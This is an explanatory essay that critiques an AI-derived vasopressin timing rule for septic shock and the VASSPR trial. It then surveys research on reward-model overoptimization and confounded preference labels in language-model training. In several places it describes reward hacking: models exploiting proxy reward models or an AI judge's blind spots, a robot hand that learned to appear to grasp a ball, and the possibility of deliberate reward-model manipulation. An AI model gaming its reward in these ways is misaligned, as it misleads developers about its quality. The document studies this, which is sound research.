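Late antibiotics are a plausible explanation. Suppose 60% of patients got antibiotics late when their care departed from the rule, against 30% when it matched, and that late antibiotics raise the risk of death by half. Even if vasopressin had no effect, deaths would be 13% more common among the patients whose care departed from the rule (1.30/1.15 = 1.13), slightly more than the 11% that needs explaining. These percentages are invented, but OVISS has no data on antibiotics that could rule them out.

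To create a false benefit, a confounder would have to increase adherence to the rule and reduce mortality, as prompt antibiotics might. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead describe the necessary confounder as one that increases both by more than 45%, which would hide a benefit. The result may be more robust than 1.46 suggests, because death within any single hour is rare, and the version of the formula for rare outcomes, which omits the square root, gives 1.77.

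The researchers also ran two falsification tests, in which an association would have been a sign of bias. One replaced the outcome with whether death occurred in an odd- or even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the association was not significant. This is some evidence against errors in the data or the statistical model, but little evidence against confounding. Severe illness makes death more likely in both odd and even hours, so the test could miss a hidden difference in severity.

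The other test replaced the rule with a crude one, starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Matching this rule was not associated with survival either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Doctors' unrecorded impressions can influence whether care matches the crude rule, so this test is better at detecting confounding. But it assumes that a blanket early start has no effect, and OVISS set out partly to learn whether vasopressin should start earlier. If starting early does help, that benefit could cancel out a bias from confounding.

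In a third check, the researchers added hospital and intensive-care-unit features to their model and called the results consistent. Among patients from the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals, who made up more than half of the external group, the odds ratio moved to 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

Other observational studies show how hard it is to separate the effect of when vasopressin is started from the effect of how ill the patient is. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) discusses one in which patients died more often if they were on high doses of norepinephrine or had high lactate when vasopressin started. Rimawi attributes the higher mortality to how ill these patients were by then, rather than to the exact timing.

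de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, looked at 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among the 57 patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, an irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation developed in 47.4% of those who got vasopressin too early by this standard and in 13.2% of those who did not get it despite reaching the threshold. Those percentages correspond to 9 of 19 patients and 5 of 38. De Nadal warns that the groups are small and that doctors may have had reasons for starting early that also made complications more likely.

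### Results that changed with the settings

Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with different settings. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11), which was not statistically significant. The association also lost significance when they used two-hour blocks and when they weighted each part of the reward equally.

The original rule may still be useful. Its result is compatible with that of the 0.95 version, whose interval includes 0.81. But each change of settings produces a different rule, and doctors have no obvious medical reason to prefer one-hour blocks to two-hour blocks. If only one of several reasonable versions has a clear association with survival, that association may be partly due to luck.

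When the discount factor changed, the importance-sampling results stayed similar, but the association with survival shrank by about half. A rule can therefore keep its advantage in reward while losing much of its apparent advantage in survival, which is a reason to examine the reward's components.

### When small rewards outweigh a death

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to teach clinicians how to read studies of this kind. They praise its external validation and the breadth of its checks, but they have doubts about the reward. The program loses 20 points if the patient dies and gains 1 each time the norepinephrine dose decreases. It can gain that point many times during one stay, so the total can exceed the penalty for death.

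Suppose one patient's norepinephrine dose falls in 25 different hours, and she later dies. Another patient recovers quickly, with the dose falling in only four hours, and goes home. Counting only these two parts of the reward, and ignoring the discount, their totals are:

Patient who dies: 25 × 1 − 20 = +5

Patient who survives: 4 × 1 = +4

Discounting makes this worse because the penalty for death comes last. If the first patient's dose falls in each of the first 25 hours and she dies at hour 60, the small rewards are worth about 22 points after discounting and the penalty only about 11, so her total rises to about 11. Subtracting a point whenever the dose goes up would not fully solve the problem, since doctors can raise a dose in one large step and lower it in many small ones.

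Vasopressin is especially likely to increase this reward because it raises blood pressure, which allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, and both changes earn points. The SOFA score also depends partly on the norepinephrine dose, so the same reduction can earn points twice. A program could therefore learn to give vasopressin to nearly everyone even if the drug had no effect on survival. Komorowski and colleagues had left blood pressure out of their reward because a treatment can improve such measurements without helping the patient. Developers who reward chatbots for pleasing users similarly risk increasing the reward without helping the user.

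There is some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers evaluated each part of the reward separately, the rule scored higher on every part, including death, where it gained 29 points. However, that estimate also comes from importance sampling. With a penalty of 20 points per death, preventing every death among the external patients would raise the average reward by about 8 points, or 16 if survival earned a matching bonus. The 29-point gain therefore appears to be on some other scale and does not convert directly into lives saved.

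A better check would be to retrain the program with a reward in which the small gains could never add up to more than the penalty for death, as Murray and colleagues suggest. The equal-weights analysis instead made death less important, and the association with survival was no longer significant. We would expect this if rewarding the surrogate measures led the program to a rule that was worse for survival, though other explanations are possible.

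Murray and colleagues are less convincing on the discount factor. They say the values tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, all heavily emphasize long-term rewards, and they would have liked tests of 0.5 to 0.7 as well. But with hourly decisions, a factor of 0.90 already reduces a reward 24 hours away to 8% of its full value.

### Weak comparisons and missing information

OVISS also compared clinicians with three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still low at least 12 hours after shock began. All three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds are not clinically relevant and propose 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min, and six hours instead.

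The study's own figures support the objection. Three-quarters of the external patients who received vasopressin were on no more than 0.69 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine when it started, so a threshold of 0.7 would start it later than doctors usually do. Beating such a rule can't show that a neural network or any other complex program is necessary. If starting earlier helps, a simple rule to do so might work as well.

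The program also lacked data that doctors use on antibiotics, bacterial culture results, and whether surgeons had drained or removed the source of the infection. Like the AI Clinician, it made each decision from the patient's current state alone. Murray and colleagues add that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock by the standard criteria in two of the databases, MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital eICU-CRD.

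When shock began, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a mechanical ventilator, compared with 1% of those from MIMIC-IV. A gap this large probably reflects how the databases record ventilation more than how ill the patients were. This is a problem because ventilation was one of the features describing each patient.

Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They note that the data omit the source of infection and when it was controlled, and can't fully capture a doctor's subjective judgement. They also suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may watch their patients more closely, which could improve survival regardless of the drug's effect. The rule covers only when to start the drug, not how to dose it or when to stop, and they say it would need randomized trials before being used at the bedside.

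### Earlier trials of vasopressin

The best-known earlier trial, the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST), randomly assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, and neither doctors nor patients knew which, according to NEJM Clinician. Critical Care Reviews reports that 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died after 28 days. The risk ratio was 0.90, but the confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.08 includes a risk ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

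VASST provides little evidence about very early treatment. Patients in the vasopressin group waited an average of 11.9 hours after qualifying for the trial to receive the drug, as NEJM Clinician reports, while the OVISS rule typically starts it after four. There was a hint that vasopressin helped patients with less severe shock, defined as those on less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute. For a 75 kg person, that threshold is 0.2 µg/kg/min, the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this result as support. But the test for a difference between severity groups gave a p-value of 0.10, so a difference at least that large would arise about one time in ten if the drug's effect did not depend on severity.

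A second trial, VANISH, tested vasopressin instead of norepinephrine as the initial treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite both trials as evidence that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine and similar drugs. This reduction makes the surrogate rewards easier to obtain, but it does not show that more patients survive. Murray and colleagues quote a pooled estimate from trials of vasopressin and related drugs, which gives a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS association corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, close to the favourable end of that range. Murray and colleagues consider this result better than expected and advise caution.

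### The VASSPR trial

None of those trials directly compared early with late vasopressin, but the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) did. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which began in February 2024, before OVISS appeared, and covers 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Nurses start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other.

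Each hospital started with a randomly chosen strategy and switched strategies every month. A patient's group depended on where and when treatment for shock began, so doctors could not steer sicker patients into one group. Doctors could still override the threshold for a patient, but the analysis kept that patient in the assigned group. This protects the comparison from confounding, but it makes any true effect look smaller if doctors often depart from the strategy.

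Fewer deaths with the lower threshold would have supported OVISS's general advice to start vasopressin earlier, but would also have suggested that a simple dose threshold was enough to get much of the benefit. More deaths would have been a serious warning about a rule that gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. No difference would count against a general move to earlier vasopressin, but would leave open whether it helps some patients and harms others.

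The trial found no significant difference. Europa Press's *Sepsis* (2026) reports that 3,959 adults took part and that survival, time since leaving hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with earlier vasopressin. Peltan concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether patients get worse before starting an expensive drug they may not need. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier treatment did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

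VASSPR was more likely than not to detect an effect of the size that OVISS suggested, though it could have missed it. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths of 5.4 percentage points, from 33.0% to 27.6%. With the 3,959 patients in the trial, they would have had the same chance of detecting a fall of roughly 3.9 points. They expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, and 40% of that group to die under the later strategy. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to that group, its deaths would fall by about five points, and deaths across the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 points, slightly less than the 3.9 points detectable with 80% power.

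The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which uses lactate, the SOFA score and other measurements. As with the AI Clinician, a rule that adapts to each patient might help where a fixed strategy does not. OVISS's own test of starting vasopressin in every patient at two hours also found no benefit, which fits that view. But the rule starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, so any advantage over a fixed strategy would have to come mostly from its timing, not from its choice of patients. The evidence for that timing is an association that faded when the researchers changed the block length or the discount factor.

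To test the program, hospitals would have to randomly assign some patients to its hourly advice and others to a fixed threshold. The VASSPR trial took place during ordinary care, with thresholds written into electronic orders and pop-up reminders for doctors. Europa Press reports that the hospital group is already using the same infrastructure to launch other trials.

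## Language models optimized too far against a reward model

Comparing earlier with later vasopressin required 13 hospitals and 3,959 patients, but researchers can check whether training has improved a language model by having it write new answers and asking people to judge them. This lets them observe overoptimization directly. As training continues, the reward model's score (the proxy reward) keeps rising, while a better measure of quality, the gold reward, rises for a while and then falls. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert calls this the recurring pattern in training runs. Late in training, high-scoring answers may be wordy and confident without being more helpful, or may repeat rare tokens that the reward model scores highly.

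Tracing the curve with human judges is expensive. Each point requires about 2,400 comparisons to estimate, within two percentage points, how often people prefer the new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a neural network in place of the judges.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

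They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Oberst and Sontag's simulated patients had made a similar check possible for sepsis policies, because in both cases the researchers know the ground truth, although it is artificial.

One of the prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores for single prompts vary this erratically, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

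### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They found that these formulas fit the average gold reward, counted from zero for the original model:

Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to the results and differ between proxies. Roughly, α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization lowers it. (Researchers often also write β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.)

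Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At twice that distance, 61% of the peak gain remains, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. With 60,000 responses, the gain has fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n would therefore require too much compute long before it could erase the gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a developer can keep training and the finished model still writes only one response per prompt.

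The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it because it fit better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the formulas for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a formula for reinforcement learning in which the loss grows in proportion to the KL divergence. That form belongs to best-of-n sampling, and it would predict that the gain falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks.

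KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point to produce the same improvement or the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### Larger proxies, more data and the KL penalty

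As the proxy reward model got larger, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. On the study's measure of prediction error, random guessing scores 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the error to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

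Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable language model finds the reward model's flaws sooner, though they compared only two sizes. Their 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold reward than their usual, smaller model and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and the researchers warned that their formulas may break down for models that are.

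The KL penalty kept the language model closer to its starting point, but it did not change the gold reward at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues compared its effect to stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their settings, and they ran all their other experiments without a penalty.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that a response's expected advantage in gold score is then

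proxy advantage × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is really about one point better than average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but picking higher scores still gives better responses, however far the search goes.

The gold reward can fall only if the proxy's errors are worse for some responses than for others. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from, and its scores are less reliable there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), gives much the same explanation.

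Unusual sepsis treatments cause the same problem, as in the earlier example of ten harmful dose combinations with two patients each. In both fields, the search tends to end where the estimate is most inflated, and the largest errors tend to occur where data are scarce.

### Three responses and a weaker penalty

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out exactly. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways:

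| Response | Original probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that people happened to favor in their choices. The poor response has so much of this feature that it scores highest of the three.

This proxy would look good in an ordinary test. If a developer drew pairs of responses from the original model and ignored pairs in which both were the same, the proxy would pick the better response 92% of the time. It is wrong only when the rare poor response appears.

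With the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, Gans's numbers give:

| Penalty weight | Probability of good response | Probability of poor response | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
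| Approaching zero | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces fair responses with good ones. Once the fair responses are almost gone, training can raise the proxy score further only by replacing good responses with poor ones. Quality peaks at a weight of about 0.035, and below about 0.008 the trained model is worse than the original. This decline can't be detected from the proxy score, which rises by 0.005 as the weight falls from 0.03 to 0.01, while quality drops by 0.077.

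Best-of-n sampling gives the same pattern. With four responses to choose from, average quality rises to 0.844, because the poor response is usually absent. With 16 responses, it appears at least once 28% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.762. With 100, average quality falls to 0.466.

If the proxy scores had matched true quality, weakening the penalty could only have helped. The damage comes from a single response whose score is modestly too high. Because that response is rare, the error is hidden during testing and the damage is delayed, but not prevented.

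A developer could still find the problem easily by reading the trained model's responses. At a weight of 0.005, about seven in ten are the poor one, so anyone who read ten would probably notice. Nobody can check a sepsis policy this way without treating patients according to its advice. The AI Clinician's estimated value is comparable to the proxy column in the table, and its developers had no way to fill in the quality column.

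### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit.

They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They measured how often GPT-4 judged the new summaries better than the ones in the dataset.

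As the models moved further from their starting point, they won more often at first and then less often. With weak penalties, the largest models typically did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models began to get worse almost immediately. IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

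The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fit these results well, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. But a simple parabola in d fit about equally well, so the experiment supports the claim that performance rises and then falls more strongly than it supports any particular formula.

The usual signs of successful training did not help in choosing when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred was clearly related to the win rate. Similarly, Ren and Liao had found that the sepsis program with the lower prediction error was the one that recommended less treatment as lactate rose.

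Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to what the preference data leave undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose a model can give responses A, B and C, and starts with A and B equally likely. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with either. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the model gives each of them half the time or gives each 1% of the time and C the other 98%.

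They saw this happen when they trained a simple network on one comparison between two sequences of actions in a small experiment. All three methods reduced the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the data.

DPO comes closer than ordinary RLHF to the problem of untried doses in Q-learning. Fitting the comparisons in DPO can change the probability of a response that nobody has compared, and nothing in the data corrects the change. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them, even if badly. Basic DPO learns from a fixed dataset, as the sepsis programs did. The developer can have people judge samples from the finished model, but this takes a separate effort.

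### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they could not find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one by repeating the experiment with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

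For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any number of responses produced. These peaks rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M:

peak gold reward ≈ a + b √(log M)

In their main test, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between proxies. A straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%.

With growth this slow, extra data soon bring very little improvement. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raised the peak, but if the formula continues to hold, raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion. The formula may be too pessimistic, since one based on log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxies and implies 150 million. Either number is far more than a developer could collect from people.

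Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit of this form mathematically. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a bell curve. The best of m responses is then on average no more than √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses and gives no information about any others. So even a perfect use of the comparisons could do no better than picking the best of those 2M, only some of which would suit a given prompt.

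A second limit comes from the KL divergence K, since a model that has moved that far can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Whichever limit is lower applies:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the chance that a response in the data suits the prompt. The formula implies that a developer should let K grow in step with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons would justify an increase of only about 0.7 in the KL divergence. Moving further than the data support can't raise the limit, and it risks overoptimization.

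The mathematics concerns the best achievable gain, so it does not predict how steeply quality falls after the peak. It also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing their quality. A developer who collects comparisons of the optimized model's own responses chooses pairs partly by their scores, and so might do better than the formula predicts.

Aouad and colleagues approximated a full run of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among those they had already sampled, much as in the three-response example. They named real policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

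### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

The main objection to these experiments is that a gold reward model is not human judgement. On the riddle, the gold model scored the definition of a pothole slightly above the right answer, "A sponge", so a proxy that matched it perfectly would have made the same mistake.

The gold model is also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas the InstructGPT contractors often disagreed with one another. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistency by choosing labels at random, with probabilities based on the difference between the two gold scores. This changed about a third of the labels. The peaks still followed nearly the same pattern, but fit it somewhat less closely.

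A third concern is that the gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiment were all versions of GPT-3. Networks built and trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes, and Gao and colleagues list this as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. If a proxy and a gold model both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score will keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. Quality as judged by people could then peak earlier than the experiment suggests.

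None of this undermines the basic finding. Each proxy had a well-defined target, with perfectly consistent labels and up to 90,000 examples, and the gold reward still fell under strong optimization. Human preferences are unlikely to be an easier target. The experiments are much weaker evidence for specific values. A developer can't use their α and β to calculate when to stop training a commercial chatbot, and would need people to judge samples from that chatbot as training proceeds.

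The objection also matters less where developers no longer rely on people for the labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons. Gao and colleagues used almost the same setup, so their results apply quite directly to the gap between the reward model and the AI judge. They do not cover the further gap between the AI judge and people, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The automatic checkers that developers use for mathematics and programming avoid errors in predicting people's preferences, but a checker that tests only the final answer fully rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

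Even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly could mislead, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that OpenAI trained with human feedback to grasp a ball, but that learned to look as though it was grasping it. More labels from people watching from the same angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

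## Preference labels that mix quality with other causes

People who compare two answers may pick one for reasons other than its quality. Papers on RLHF often call this confounding, a term statisticians use when, for example, severity of illness affects both a patient's treatment and the outcome. Preference data can contain confounding in the statistical sense, but much of what is called confounding has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

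### Answers drawn at random

In one respect, a set of comparisons is closer to a randomized trial than to a hospital record. When a language model writes two answers for a person to compare, it receives only the prompt, which the reward model will also receive. If one answer is longer, the difference comes from random sampling and not from something noticed about the reader, whereas a doctor might stop a drug because the family has chosen comfort care.

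Even with perfectly randomized data, though, a reward model will learn to favour long answers if raters prefer them regardless of content. Randomizing whole answers also doesn't separate the effects of their features. A trial of a pill containing two drugs can show that the pill works without showing which drug is responsible. Similarly, if longer answers tend to be more complete, raters' choices may not show whether they preferred the length or the completeness.

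Collecting more opinions helps only with random disagreement, because contradictory labels largely cancel out but a bias that most raters share does not. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chat system built on Llama 3.1. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained on all their labels, including the contradictory ones, matched unanimous judgements 70.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs.

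Preference data can be confounded in the same way as clinical data when developers collect it from ordinary use instead of arranged comparisons. Suppose subscribers get a stronger model that writes longer answers, and they also click "thumbs up" more readily because they are more enthusiastic users. Long answers will then look better than they are, unless the records show who subscribes. Upvotes on question-and-answer sites can be similarly misleading because early answers have more time to collect votes. If early answers tend to be short, short answers will look better than they are.

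The *CharacterFlywheel* developers could avoid this by randomizing. When raters compared two versions over a whole conversation, the developers randomly chose which reply to continue the conversation with, regardless of which one the rater preferred, so that the history would not favour either version. After launch, they randomly assigned users to the old or new version and compared the two groups' activity over a week.

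### When users write their own prompts

Confounding also arises because the person who judges the answers has often written the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a causal graph in which a user variable, such as profession or purpose, affects both the prompt and the value the user places on each answer. Assigning prompts at random removes the effect on the prompt but not the effect on the value, because people still want different things.

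Their example is a chatbot used by both medical experts and other people. Experts ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 comparisons between a technical answer and a plain one. Experts write 450 of the 500 specialist prompts and 50 of the 500 everyday ones. Whatever the prompt, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users choose it 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 75% of the comparisons on specialist prompts and 35% on everyday prompts. A reward model would learn that specialist prompts call for technical answers, although the type of prompt didn't affect anyone's preference. A patient without medical expertise who asked about her own rare disease would get a technical answer, which non-experts reject 70% of the time.

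This is true confounding, but it distorts the apparent effect of the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count the prompt and both answers together as the "treatment", whereas a developer normally chooses only the answer. Among people who currently ask specialist questions, 75% of choices favour the technical answer, so the reward model is right about them on average. It is wrong for the minority, and it could be wrong for most users if the mix changed, for instance if a hospital offered the chatbot to patients. Confounding by severity is worse because it can make the estimated effect of a drug wrong even for the patients in the records.

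To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data, mostly to ordinary requests, and the less harmful answer in the other half, mostly to prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The rater's aim was therefore correlated with the type of prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had used GPT-3.5 to add labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to an ordinary request was less harmful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which aim and prompt type were paired as in the original data ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%.

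They trained three reward models on each set. The basic design took the rater's aim as an extra input. The two-headed design converted each answer into a shared internal summary, then scored it with a separate output for each aim. The adversarial design added a network that was trained to predict the aim from the summary, and trained the summary to make this prediction harder, so that the summary would carry less information about the type of prompt. The table gives the models' accuracy on new comparisons in which aim and prompt type did not match.

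| Training pairs with matching aim and prompt | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matching combinations, accuracy rose as the confounding got stronger, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the basic design and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would have seen an improvement.

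The adversarial design helped most when mismatched examples were scarce, but it did not help when there were none. Having none is a problem of support, like trying to learn what happens to untreated patients when doctors treat everyone. The researchers also told the models each rater's aim, which real developers rarely know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking users for their reasons or inferring their aims from past conversations. The low accuracies partly reflect noisy labels, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time when both were judging by the same standard.

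### Raters with different aims

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Hidden context can distort the learned reward even if it doesn't affect which prompts and answers people see, so it need not be a confounder. The closest clinical parallel is a drug that helps some patients and harms others. A randomized trial gives the correct average effect of such a drug, whereas a reward model trained on pooled comparisons may be wrong even about how good an answer is on average.

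Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers.

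Their numerical example works with ten raters and three answers. The first three rows show how much each rater values each answer.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

(The published Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, because they also count each answer as tying with itself.)

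Answer A has by far the highest average value, and six in ten raters prefer it to each alternative. But nine in ten prefer B to C, which gives B the most wins overall. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these results gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so the optimizer would steer the language model towards B. If the behaviour policy (the model that wrote the answers) had never produced C, A would have scored highest. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the behaviour policy produced.

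Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Crediting Dai and Fleisig, the paper also notes that the analogy between elections and language model training is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless different answers and changes as developers collect data.

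Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, even though poorer students badly need the information and the change is only a small convenience for the majority.

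More comparisons can't fix this. Suppose half the raters value answer B three points above answer A, and the other half value it one point below. B is better by one point on average. If instead half value B one point above A and half value it three points below, B is worse by one point on average. If raters choose the answer they value more, each answer wins half the time in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the cases apart.

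Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting strength of feeling is also risky, because a small group with extreme preferences could dominate. They also show that standard training ranks answers by average value if opinions vary in the same way for every answer. The problem arises for answers that divide people, such as a helpful reply to a harmful request.

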